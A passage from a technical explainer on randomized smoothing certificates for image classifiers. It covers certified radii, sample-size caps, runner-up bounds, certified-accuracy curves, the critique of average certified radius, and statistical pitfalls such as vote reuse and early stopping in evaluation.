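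CERTIFY returns a false class or radius with probability at most α over the noise drawn for one input. The certificate applies to the ideal classifier g.

### Three cases

The following cases all use σ = 0.5, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001.

With **99,000 votes for A**, the observed share is 0.99 and the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.98899. Since Φ⁻¹(0.98899) is about 2.29, the radius is just under 1.145. If the true probability were known to be 0.99, the radius would be 1.163, so sampling uncertainty reduces the radius by less than 0.02.

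If all 100,000 votes are for A, the lower bound on A's probability is α^(1/n), because a class with probability p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ. The bound is then 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.999931, and the radius is 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.91. No input can get a larger radius with these settings, even if f returns A everywhere and the true radius is infinite. The cap is about 3.8σ for any σ.

With 50,400 votes, class A has a majority, but the lower bound on its probability is 0.4991, so CERTIFY abstains. A would need at least 50,490 votes to be certified. The abstention means that the sample is too small to show that A's probability is above one half, not that the prediction is wrong or that an adversarial example exists. Little is lost by abstaining, since a true probability of 0.504 would give a radius of only 0.005. With a million samples and the same share of votes, CERTIFY would return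 a radius of about 0.003. If A's true probability is below one half, no number of samples will produce a two-class certificate.

### What n, α and σ change

More samples increase the certified radius mainly when the vote share is high. The table gives the radius for two vote shares at σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Samples n | Radius with 99% of votes | Radius with all votes (the cap) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.23 |
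| 10,000 | 1.11 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.14 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.16 | 2.17 |

Increasing the number of samples from 10,000 to a million takes a hundred times as much computation. When the top class gets 99% of the votes, this adds 0.05 to the certified radius, while the maximum certifiable radius rises by 0.57. Cohen and colleagues write that certifying a radius of 4σ at 99.9% confidence takes about 10⁵ samples, but their formula gives about 218,000, and about 24 million for 5σ.

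Changing α has less effect. Reducing it from 0.001 to 0.00001 makes the permitted failure rate a hundred times smaller, but only lowers the radius for 99,000 votes from 1.145 to 1.138 and the cap from 1.91 to 1.84. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α. There is therefore little reason to accept a weak confidence level to get better scores.

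The choice of σ matters most. At a fixed share of the vote, doubling σ doubles the radius, but more noise makes the image harder to classify. If the predicted class wins 99% of the vote at σ = 0.5, the radius is larger at σ = 1 only if that share stays above about 88%. More noise also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate base classifier for each noise level on CIFAR-10, and the smoothed classifiers were right on 83% of test images at σ = 0.12, 77% at 0.25, 66% at 0.50 and 47% at 1.00. Since g depends on σ, an evaluator who picks the σ with the largest radius for each input is not certifying a single classifier.

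The cap can help catch errors in published figures. A summary table in the paper by Cohen and colleagues lists σ = 0.50 as the best noise level for an ImageNet radius of 2.0, with 19% certified accuracy. That is impossible with 100,000 samples, because the cap at σ = 0.50 is 1.91. Their detailed results give 0% for σ = 0.50 at that radius and 19% for σ = 1.00, so the summary table evidently lists the wrong σ. The cap also explains why certified-accuracy curves, which the next section covers, suddenly drop to zero.

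Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, shows that part of this loss is avoidable. The Clopper–Pearson bound can never exceed α^(1/n), so if the true p_A is above that value, the bound is correct every time rather than the required 99.9% of the time. Voráček uses the spare failure probability by drawing a random number W between 0 and 1. When all votes agree, the bound becomes (α/W)^(1/n). In the case with 100,000 votes, W = 0.5 gives a radius of 1.92 and W = 0.01 gives 2.04. If W is below 0.001, the bound is 1 and the radius is infinite, but this happens at most 0.1% of the time, which is the failure rate that α already permits. Voráček proves that no other valid interval is tighter in general. The proof assumes a single draw of W, so the guarantee does not hold if an evaluator redraws W after seeing a disappointing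 radius.

### Prediction without a radius

A deployed system may need only the class. Cohen and colleagues provide an algorithm for this, PREDICT, which takes less compute. It runs f on n noisy copies and compares the votes for the two most common classes. If a two-sided binomial test rejects an even split between them at level α, PREDICT returns the leading class; otherwise it abstains. It returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α.

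With n = 100 and α = 0.001, if all the votes go to two classes, the leader needs at least 67 of them. PREDICT abstains when the sample is too small to separate the top two classes, whereas CERTIFY requires a class to beat all its rivals combined. If a class has 40% of the votes and the runner-up has 10%, the leader can win easily under PREDICT, but the two-class CERTIFY would abstain.

On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Over that range, its accuracy rose from 65% to 69% and its share of wrong answers rose from 23% to 30%. Therefore, g misclassifies most of the images on which PREDICT abstained with 100 samples but not with 10,000. A prediction with 100 samples took 0.15 seconds.

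These rates are for unaltered images. An adversary can raise them without leaving the certified region, because the certificate guarantees only that A remains the most likely class, perhaps by a very small margin. For the input with 99,000 votes and a radius of 1.145, the probability of A could be as low as 54% at a distance of 1.1. At that probability, PREDICT with 100 samples would abstain more than 99% of the time, even though g still returns A.

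Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which A keeps a larger lead. The half-space formula guarantees that the probability of A stays at 75% or more if the change is no longer than σ[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)], which is 0.81 for the same input. Within that distance, PREDICT with 100 samples would return A at least about 97% of the time. An evaluator of a deployed system should report this smaller radius if abstentions cause serious problems.

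### Using the runner-up class

Setting p_B to 1 − p_A reduces the certified radius whenever the remaining votes are spread over several classes. Cohen and colleagues considered this loss small because, in their experiments, most of the remaining votes usually went to a single runner-up. The simplification became standard, and *RRISE* still used it in June 2026.

The loss can be large when the noise is strong. Suppose that in the case with 50,400 votes for A, the runner-up B has 30,000 and the other classes share 19,600. The two-class method abstains, while the full formula, with separate bounds on A and B, gives a radius of about 0.13. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1 and α = 0.001, Voráček found that bounding the runner-up separately raised the mean certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61, a gain of 22%, without retraining the model.

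The certificate now depends on two bounds, and the chance that either one fails must stay below α. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes this as a problem of simultaneous confidence intervals. It also warns that Sison and Glaz's well-known method for computing such intervals is approximate, so the true confidence can be slightly lower than 1 − α.

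Voráček divides α between the two bounds, for example α/2 for each. The true runner-up is unknown, so he bounds whichever rival received the most votes. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, call this division an error. They argue that all c classes need valid intervals at once, which requires α/c for each, and support this with a counterexample.

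Voráček's division is valid if the certifier has already chosen A from separate samples, as CERTIFY does. Let B be the rival with the highest true probability. B is unknown, but it is fixed before the votes are counted. The rival with the most votes has at least as many as B, so its upper bound is at least as high as B's. The certificate can therefore fail only if the bound on A or the bound on B fails, and each fails with probability at most α/2. This argument does not directly apply if the same votes also choose A, as they do in the main text of Delattre and colleagues.

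An evaluator who wants to avoid the dispute can use the stricter correction, which often reduces the radius only slightly. In the example above, the radius is 0.127 with α/2, 0.126 with α divided by 10, as for CIFAR-10, and 0.124 with α divided by 1,000, as for ImageNet. The reduction is larger for inputs near the cap. With 10,000 samples at σ = 0.5, the cap falls from 1.60 for the two-class method to 1.50 when α is divided by 1,000.

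Delattre and colleagues reduce this loss by grouping classes. Their method uses the n₀ samples to identify A and a runner-up, and places all other classes in one group. While that group has more votes than the runner-up, the method moves the class with the most votes out of it and into a group of its own. It then draws n fresh samples, bounds each group's probability at level α divided by the number of groups (counting A as one), and uses the highest rival bound as p_B. This is sound because an upper bound on a group also holds for each class in it. The method typically needed three to five groups. With three, the cap in the ImageNet example is 1.58 instead of 1.50.

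They tested the method at α = 0.001 with n₀ = 100 and n = 10,000, on 500 ImageNet images and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Separate bounds for all the classes certified more than the two-class method at high noise levels and less at low ones. The grouping method came close to the better of the two in each case and beat both at some intermediate settings, with slightly larger gains on ImageNet. They present these results as curves and do not state an average gain.

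Some larger radii are reported for weaker claims. The same paper by Delattre and colleagues also proposes a radius based on the network's local Lipschitz constant, but they can only estimate that constant, so they describe the resulting accuracies as approximations rather than guarantees. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) reports radii up to 20.93% larger on CIFAR-10, but the guarantee is only that the prediction will either stay the same or become uncertain. An adversary could still make such a system reject the input, so the figure is not comparable with a radius within which the class must stay the same.

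## Summarising smoothing certificates over a test set

CERTIFY handles one image at a time, so running it on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 produces 10,000 results. Researchers condense these into either a curve or a single average. The choice matters because one defence can have a higher average than another but fall below it on parts of the curve.

### Certified-accuracy curves

The certified accuracy at radius r is the share of all test inputs for which CERTIFY returns the correct class with a radius of at least r. At a given radius, it measures the same thing as VRA, except that each certificate may be wrong with probability α. This is why Cohen and colleagues call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy. The next section covers how these errors add up over a test set.

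To draw the curve, the evaluator fixes one σ, runs CERTIFY once on every input, and counts the successes at each radius r. For example, on a test set of ten images, CERTIFY might return the wrong class for two, abstain on one, and return the right class for seven, with radii 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.9. The certified accuracy would then be 70% at radius 0, 40% at 0.5, 20% at 1.0, 10% at 1.5 and zero at 2.0.

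The abstention counts as a failure at every radius, including zero. It stays in the denominator, as an undecided input does in VRA. Leaving it out would raise the first figure from 70% to 78%.

Cohen and colleagues treat the value at radius 0 as the ordinary accuracy of the smoothed classifier. This value usually underestimates that accuracy slightly, because the smoothed classifier still predicts the most likely class when no class has a majority. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, CERTIFY gave 67% at radius 0, while PREDICT, using 10,000 samples per image, classified 69% of images correctly.

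Certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows, so the values reported at radii 0.5 and 1.0 bound all the values between them. The curve drops to zero at the cap of about 3.8σ. A larger sample would raise the cap and move the drop to the right.

### The best value over several noise levels

Papers often report results for several values of σ together. Cohen and colleagues did this for ImageNet in 2019, using n = 100,000, α = 0.001 and a subsample of 500 test images.

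| σ | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 12% |
| Best of the three | 67% | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

The paper's headline figures, 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0, are in the bottom row, called an envelope. With 500 images, each figure has a sampling margin of about ±4 points.

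No single classifier has all the accuracies in the bottom row. A user who needs a radius of 2.0 has to take the σ = 1.00 classifier, which is right on 44% of unaltered images, but someone who saw only the envelope would expect 67%. Cohen and colleagues prevent this misunderstanding in their summary table by printing the σ and the ordinary accuracy next to each value, although the σ printed at radius 2.0 is wrong, as already noted.

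Running all three classifiers on each image and keeping the largest radius does not achieve the envelope, because an adversary's change can also alter which classifier has the largest radius. If the σ = 0.25 classifier has the largest radius at x and the σ = 1.00 classifier has the largest at x + δ, the certificate at x covers only the first classifier. The second may return a different class at x + δ.

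Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that σ may depend on the input as long as it stays constant throughout the certified region. A first smoothed model chooses σ for the image, and CERTIFY computes a radius within which that choice stays the same. A second smoothed model then classifies the image with the chosen σ, and its prediction has its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and each certificate is given a failure probability of α/2. This produces a single classifier with a single curve, and each prediction takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

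On CIFAR-10, the dual method's certified accuracy exceeded that of earlier methods with input-dependent noise by 15.6% at radius 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0. These gains are relative, so a 20% gain over a method that certified 40% of images would mean certifying 48%.

### Results from 2025

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, a second paper from the same group, by Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), contains the most useful recent comparison because it lists every σ separately. They certified each network with n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. The table shows three of their seven training methods on CIFAR-10. Gaussian training adds noise to the training images. CAT-RS uses different losses for easy and hard inputs. The "easy-input" method is their own. The ACR column is explained below.

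| Training | σ | ACR | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 0.486 | 81.3% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CAT-RS | 0.25 | 0.562 | 76.3% | 58.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Easy-input | 0.25 | 0.564 | 76.6% | 59.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gaussian | 0.50 | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CAT-RS | 0.50 | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 0% |
| Easy-input | 0.50 | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% | 0% |
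| Gaussian | 1.00 | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| CAT-RS | 1.00 | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 24.9% | 19.3% |
| Easy-input | 1.00 | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 25.6% | 20.6% |

On ImageNet, the best certified accuracies in their comparison are 55.8% at radius 0.5 (σ = 0.25), 44.0% at 1.0 (σ = 0.5) and 27.0% at 2.0 (σ = 1.0). These improve on the 2019 figures by 7 or 8 points with the same architecture, ResNet-50. They form an envelope over training methods as well as σ, since the value at radius 1.0 comes from a different method than the other two. Almost all the ImageNet percentages for the easy-input method are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test set of 500 images. If so, most of the differences between the leading methods are smaller than the sampling error.

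Changing the base model has brought larger gains. Denoised smoothing puts a noise-removing network in front of an ordinary classifier and treats the pair as the base classifier f. The certificate stays valid because the smoothing theorem assumes nothing about f. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) use a pretrained diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise in one step. The diffusion model's errors produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on, so they search for the noise that causes the most damaging errors and train the classifier on the resulting images. They report 79% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images and certified accuracies of 74% at radius 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 56% at 1.5.

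Even so, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes smoothing as still limited to small attacks and harmful to ordinary accuracy. The CIFAR-10 table supports this. Every method loses at least 27 points at radius 0 when σ rises from 0.25 to 1.00.

### The average certified radius

The average certified radius (ACR) reduces the curve to one number, the mean certified radius over the test set. Misclassified images and abstentions count as zero. In the ten-image example, the seven radii add up to 5.6, so the ACR is 0.56.

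ACR also equals the area under the certified-accuracy curve. An image with radius R raises the curve by 1/n from 0 to R, where n is now the number of test images, and so adds R/n to the area. If one classifier's curve lies above another's at every radius, its ACR is therefore higher too, so comparing ACRs can be misleading only when the curves cross.

Because the ACR is the area under the certified accuracy curve, it can be checked against published accuracies. Hedayatnia and colleagues list an ACR of 1.367 with their four ImageNet accuracies. At σ = 0.5 with 100,000 samples, a curve through those accuracies has to end at a radius of 1.91, and the area under it can be at most about 1.31. The listed ACR would therefore require a larger σ, a much larger sample, or a different classifier from the one behind some of the accuracies. Readers need to know the σ behind each number before treating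 the row as one curve.

Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using ACR for smoothing. Their first argument is that a classifier that returns the same class for every image can have an arbitrarily large ACR. That class wins every vote, so the images that belong to it have radii equal to the cap, which grows without limit as the number of samples increases. With K equally common classes, the ACR is the cap divided by K.

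This growth is too slow to matter in practice. To reach the table's best ACR of 0.844 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, the constant classifier would need more than 10^17 samples per image. An evaluator can raise its ACR much more easily by increasing σ, because noise doesn't affect a constant classifier. With the usual 100,000 samples and σ = 2.5, its ACR is 0.95, higher than any in the table, although its accuracy is 10%.

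The number of samples can also change the ranking of two classifiers. Sun and colleagues imagine a test set with two equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One classifier always returns the same class, and the other gives the correct class a 90% probability on every image.

| Samples per image | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, 90% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
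| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The classifier with the higher ACR changes twice, though the two differ by less than 0.01 in the last two rows. Beyond 200 samples, the constant classifier's ACR is always higher. At 100,000 samples it is about 1.91, compared with about 1.26 for the other classifier, even though the constant classifier is right on only half the images and the other is right on all of them.

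The problem is that the radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), rises very steeply when p_A, the probability of the top class under noise, is close to 1. Its slope is about 2.5σ just above one half, 37σ at 0.99 and 297σ at 0.999, and it passes 1,000σ at about 0.9997. An increase that leaves p_A below one half adds nothing. In Sun and colleagues' example with σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds as much to the ACR as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one.

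### How ACR has shaped the field

Sun and colleagues searched four major conferences from 2020 to 2024 and found 13 smoothing papers that proposed general methods and used the standard certification algorithm. Ten of these customised the model and claimed the best results to date. Eight of the ten reported ACR, and seven made the claim without improving certified accuracy at every radius, so their claim rested on ACR alone.

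The specialised training methods lose accuracy on hard images. On CIFAR-10, they all have lower accuracy at radius 0 than Gaussian training with the same σ. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS gains 14.8 points at radius 1.0 and loses 6.4 at radius 0. Sun and colleagues measured how strongly each image influences the model's parameters during training. An easy image had 0.45 times the influence of a hard one under Gaussian training and 4.28 times under CAT-RS.

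The easy-input method aims for a record ACR by deliberately favouring easy images. It starts with Gaussian training, discards images with a low p_A partway through, trains on easy images more often, and searches for noise that still makes the model misclassify them. At σ = 1.0 it discarded 42% of the training images and still reached an ACR of 0.844, compared with 0.815 for CAT-RS.

That is a clear lead, but the other two CIFAR-10 records are not. Over three training runs, the method's mean ACR was 0.561 at σ = 0.25, compared with 0.562 for CAT-RS, and 0.759 at σ = 0.5 (standard deviation 0.001), compared with 0.757. On ImageNet, the method achieved between 85% and 97% of the best rival's gain over Gaussian training.

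Discarding hard images was also less harmful than the argument implies. At σ = 0.5, discarding alone left accuracy at radius 0 almost unchanged (68.4%, compared with 68.7%) and raised certified accuracy at every larger radius in the table. Most of the loss on hard images came from the search for difficult noise. Discarding alone lowered accuracy substantially only at σ = 1.0, by about 5 points at radius 0. The experiment shows that a method can rank first on ACR while doing worse on hard images. This is enough to rule out ACR as the sole basis for a record, though it does not establish that every gain in ACR comes from neglecting hard images.

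### When one number is enough

A single number is convenient for tuning a model. Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023) defend ACR in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, arguing that it reflects both robustness and accuracy. Because each misclassified input contributes zero, ACR doesn't automatically rise with σ. In the CIFAR-10 table, for example, Gaussian training has a lower ACR at σ = 1.0 than at 0.5.

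They also propose comparing defences at equal ordinary accuracy instead of equal σ, because two methods can trade accuracy for robustness very differently at the same σ. This excludes the constant classifier from the comparison and makes ACR much safer to use. In Sun and colleagues' data at σ = 0.5, MACER and Consistency have similar accuracy at radius 0, 64.7% and 64.1%. Ranking them by ACR gives the right result, since Consistency has both the higher ACR (0.716 compared with 0.680) and the higher certified accuracy at every positive radius listed up to the cap.

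Matching the accuracy requires tuning the noise separately for training and certification. Nandi and colleagues trained a network at σ = 1.00 and found that certifying it at 0.80 instead of 1.00 raised accuracy from 45.9% to 47.0% and ACR from 0.492 to 0.531. A report that gives one σ without saying whether it applies to training or certification is therefore incomplete.

When curves cross, the evaluator can stop averaging at the largest radius the application needs. At σ = 0.5, the easy-input method has a higher ACR than Gaussian training (0.760 versus 0.562). Up to radius 0.5, however, the area under the curve is about 0.29 for Gaussian training and 0.27 for the easy-input method, so the ranking reverses.

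### Reporting the distribution of p_A

Sun and colleagues recommend two replacements for ACR. The one for fixed n and α is the envelope, which is the best certified accuracy over all σ at each radius. It shows how well a method can do if the designer knows the radius in advance, which is a sensible research question. Certified training for deterministic verifiers likewise uses a separate network for each ε. But a user who has to deploy one classifier still needs the separate rows for each σ.

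Sun and colleagues' second suggestion, for when n and α may vary, is to report the distribution of p_A over the test set, measured with a large sample. For each p between 0.5 and 1, the evaluator states the share of images with p_A of at least p. Here p_A must be the probability of the true class. They define it in one place as the probability of the most likely class, which would count a confident error as a success.

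The advantage is that a user can work out the certified accuracy for a different sample size without running the network again. Suppose the σ = 1.0 easy-input classifier will run on a small device that can draw only 100 samples per certificate, at α = 0.01. Certifying a radius of 0.5 then requires a p_A of about 0.81. The expected certified accuracy is the share of CIFAR-10 images that reach that level, 31.6%, compared with 36.5% for 100,000 samples at α = 0.001. This is approximate because an image close to the threshold passes in some runs and fails in others.

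The distribution of p_A adds little to a detailed curve for one σ, because a radius r corresponds to a p_A of about Φ(r/σ). The conversion works in both directions, so older curves remain usable. It does not work for an envelope, which mixes several σ, or for methods that bound the runner-up class separately.

If two classifiers use the same σ and one has the larger share at every p from 0.5 to 1, that one is better for any n and α. Often neither classifier has the larger share throughout. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian training has the largest share from 0.5 to about 0.65 at every σ, while the easy-input method leads only at high values of p. The choice then depends on which radii matter to the user.

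### Comparing smoothed and deterministic results

Which method certifies more images in such a comparison can depend on the norm. Under ℓ2, the easy-input classifier at σ = 0.25 certifies 59.3% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5. SLL X-Large, the deterministic Lipschitz network described earlier, certifies 47.1% at radius 108/255, or about 0.42. Certified accuracy cannot fall as the radius shrinks, so smoothing leads by at least 12 points at that radius.

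Smoothing loses this advantage under ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 covers every ℓ∞ change up to 2/255. Interpolating between the reported radii gives the smoothed classifier a certified accuracy of about 62% at 0.435, compared with 64.4% for MTL-IBP in CTBench. Covering 8/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, at which the best smoothed classifier from Sun and colleagues certifies about 23%, compared with 35.4% for MTL-IBP. A fair comparison therefore uses the norm and radius that the application requires.

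The compute needed for inference also differs widely. A Lipschitz network predicts and certifies in about one run, whereas a smoothed classifier needs perhaps 100 runs to predict and 100,000 to certify. An evaluator can keep the compute comparable by lowering n, with the loss of accuracy calculated above, or can report the compute next to the score. Network size also affects the comparison. When Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with an earlier deterministic method on the same small architecture, smoothing did better at all but the smallest radii. With a 110-layer base network, it did better at every radius, but that result also reflects smoothing's ability to use larger networks.

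The guarantees also differ, because only the smoothing certificate can fail through sampling error. The two scores can share a table if each row is labelled with its type of guarantee.

The following table lists what a report on a smoothed classifier should state, with entries for the 2019 ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.50. The p_A entry was converted from the published curve.

| Item | Example | Why it matters |
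|---|---|---|
| Threat model | ℓ2, pixel values from 0 to 1 | Radii in other norms or scales are not comparable |
| Base classifier | ResNet-50, trained on noisy images | Larger or pretrained networks can account for a gain |
| σ in training and in certification | 0.50 in both | The two may differ, and each σ defines a separate classifier |
| Samples n₀ and n | 100 and 100,000 | n limits the largest possible radius |
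| Failure probability α | 0.001 per image | Certificates at different α are not equally strong |
| Bound and radius formula | Clopper–Pearson, two-class radius | Bounding the runner-up can raise the score without a better model |
| Test inputs | 500 ImageNet images | The sampling margin is about ±4 points |
| Certified accuracy | 57% at 0, 46% at 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 29% at 1.5, 0% at 2.0 | One row per σ prevents confusion with an envelope |
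| Failures at radius 0 | 43%, errors and abstentions together | Separate figures would show how many failures are abstentions |
| Distribution of p_A | About 0.84 or more for 46% of images, 0.98 for 37%, 0.999 for 29% | Users can recalculate the score for their own n and α |
| Computing time | 110 s to certify an image, 0.15 s to predict with 100 samples | Deterministic methods may need only one run |
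| Guarantee | Statistical, for the ideal smoothed classifier | Deterministic certificates make a stronger claim |

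## Checking the statistics behind a smoothing certificate

A smoothing certificate depends on a bound computed from random votes, and an evaluator can invalidate that bound without changing the network or the theorem. Each mistake described here can make certified radii look larger or more certain than the votes justify. Readers can find signs of most of these mistakes in the published method.

### How many inputs α covers

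CERTIFY limits the failure probability to α for each input separately. Over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at α = 0.001, an evaluator should expect up to 10 of the bounds on p_A to be too high. If every bound failed independently at the full permitted rate, the chance that all 10,000 held would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. A failure probability of at most 0.1% per image therefore doesn't justify 99.9% confidence that all the certified images are robust.

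The stronger claim requires a union bound, which limits the chance of at least one failure to the sum of the separate chances. With α = 10⁻⁷ for each of the 10,000 images, all the bounds hold together with probability at least 99.9%. The certified radii shrink only slightly. At n = 100,000, the cap on the radius falls from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and at σ = 0.5 the radius for 99,000 votes falls from 1.145 to 1.133.

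No one knows in advance how many inputs a deployed system will certify, but giving the k-th input a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)) keeps the total from exceeding α. The millionth input, with a failure probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, can still be certified up to a radius of 3.4σ.

Simultaneous confidence also matters when someone selects certificates after seeing them. If a paper displays the five images with the largest radii, the 0.1% limit does not apply to those five, because an image is more likely to be among them if its bound came out too high.

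A certificate can be true even when its lower bound on p_A fails. Suppose the true p_A is 0.99 and σ is 0.5, so the theorem gives a radius of 1.163. By luck, class A gets 99,110 votes out of 100,000. The lower bound is then just above 0.99, and CERTIFY returns a radius of 1.166. The bound has failed, but the image is still robust at radii 0.5 and 1.0, and a table of certified accuracies records only robustness at such fixed radii. Even the claim of 1.166 may be true, because a real network is often robust beyond the radius that the theorem gives. The rate of false certificates may therefore be far below α.

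The "approximate" certified accuracies of Cohen and colleagues may still include a few images that are not robust, so they also prove how to convert such a figure into a proper lower bound. If CERTIFY certifies a share a of m test images at some radius, then with probability at least 1 − ρ over the random votes,

true certified accuracy ≥ [a − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)] / (1 − α).

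With α = ρ = 0.001, the figure of 49% that Cohen and colleagues reported on 500 ImageNet images becomes 48.0%. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the correction is only about 0.2 points. Cohen and colleagues plotted the corrected and uncorrected ImageNet curves together, found that they almost overlapped, and left the correction out of their main results. Omitting it is reasonable as long as the reported accuracy is labelled "approximate". The corrected bound holds at one radius at a time, so an evaluator who wants the bounds in all seven columns of a table to hold simultaneously should divide ρ by seven. The bound also doesn't account for the choice of test images, which adds a larger error of about ±4 points on a sample of 500.

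### Separate votes for the guess and the bound

CERTIFY uses one set of votes to guess the top class and a fresh set to bound its probability. The Clopper–Pearson bound limits the failure probability for a class chosen before the count. If the certifier used a single set for both steps, that guarantee would not apply, because chance usually inflates the winner's count. For example, if ten classes are equally likely and the certifier draws 1,000 votes, each class gets 100 on average, but the winner typically gets about 115.

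The effect of reusing the votes depends on the radius formula. With the two-class radius, reuse at most doubles the failure probability. CERTIFY returns a class only if its lower bound is above one half, so the worst case is an input at which two classes each have a probability of exactly one half. Each class has a probability of at most α of getting enough votes by chance to pass, so the total failure probability is at most 2α.

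The formula with a separate runner-up has no such threshold, so any class might win by luck and receive a certificate. To reuse the votes, an evaluator can divide α by the number of classes so that the bounds for all classes hold at once. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this lowers the highest possible bound on p_A, which reduces the two-class cap from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. There's little reason to reuse votes, though, because drawing 100 extra votes for the guess adds only 0.1% to the computation.

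If a paper reports a single sample size n and no n₀, the certifier may have used the same samples to choose the top class and to count its votes, but many researchers use the standard algorithm without restating its settings. Published code shows whether it did, because a certifier that reuses samples takes both the top class and its vote count from the same array of counts.

### Stopping when the result looks good

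A fixed sample of 100,000 votes is wasteful for images that are easy to decide. Voráček points out that ten votes may already show that an image can't be certified at the required radius. For an image that is hard to decide, 100,000 votes may be too few, but the certifier has by then used up its whole allowed failure probability, so it can't simply draw more votes and test again.

A common mistake is to compute a new bound at the full α after each batch and stop once the radius is large enough. Each check is another chance for the bound to fail, so four checks can raise the failure probability to as much as 4α. If the true p_A is one half and the certifier checks after every vote from the 100th to the 100,000th, the chance that at least one bound fails rises from 0.1% to roughly 3%. With no limit on the number of votes, a bound is certain to fail eventually. Rerunning CERTIFY with a new random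 seed on images that failed certification, and keeping the better result, is the same mistake.

Valid early stopping requires a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each vote, that with probability at least 1 − α all contain the true probability. The certifier can then check the interval after any vote and stop at any point.

Voráček builds such sequences in two ways. One uses a union bound over a small number of looks. The certifier computes a new interval only when the number of votes reaches a power of two, and keeps that interval until the next look. The look after 2^k votes is allowed a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)). Doubling the sample each time keeps the number of looks small, so even the look after 131,072 votes is allowed α/306. In his experiments, Voráček looked each time the sample had grown by 10% and adjusted the failure probabilities so that they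 still summed to α.

The other construction imagines a gambler who tests a candidate value p for the probability of class A. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if p were the true value. After H votes for A out of t, the gambler estimates the probability of A as q = (H + ½)/(t + 1), then stakes that share of the wealth on A and the rest against it. A vote for A multiplies the wealth by q/p, and any other vote multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). If p is correct, the expected wealth stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The certifier therefore discards p once the wealth reaches 1/α. The remaining values form an interval, which a computer can find without simulating the bets separately for each p.

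Suppose that every vote goes to A and α = 0.001. The wealth of the gambler testing p = 0.5 passes 1,000 at the 13th vote, so the certifier can conclude that A has a majority. A test with its sample size fixed in advance would have needed only 10 votes, but it would not have let the certifier stop at any time. Certifying a radius of 2.0 at σ = 1 requires ruling out every p up to 0.977, which takes about 460 unanimous votes.

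Voráček compared both constructions with Horváth and co-authors' 2022 adaptive method. That method tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 votes in turn and uses a quarter of α for each attempt, so it also accounts for repeated looks. The table shows the average number of votes needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image can be certified at a given ℓ2 radius, with σ = 1.

| Network | Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1.25 | r = 2.0 |
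|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Earlier adaptive method | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Original | Union-bound sequence | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Original | Betting sequence | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |
| Retrained | Earlier adaptive method | 4,150 | 2,266 | 4,760 |
| Retrained | Union-bound sequence | 2,665 | 1,674 | 3,717 |
| Retrained | Betting sequence | 2,206 | 1,665 | 3,932 |

The betting sequence used between 1.2 and 3.7 times fewer votes than the earlier method. Voráček's main text reports only the first network, where the savings are larger. Most of the gain over the standard 100,000 votes comes from adapting the sample size at all, since even the earlier method averaged fewer than 5,000. The averages depend on how many images have a p_A close to the threshold, which probably explains why retraining the same architecture changed them so much.

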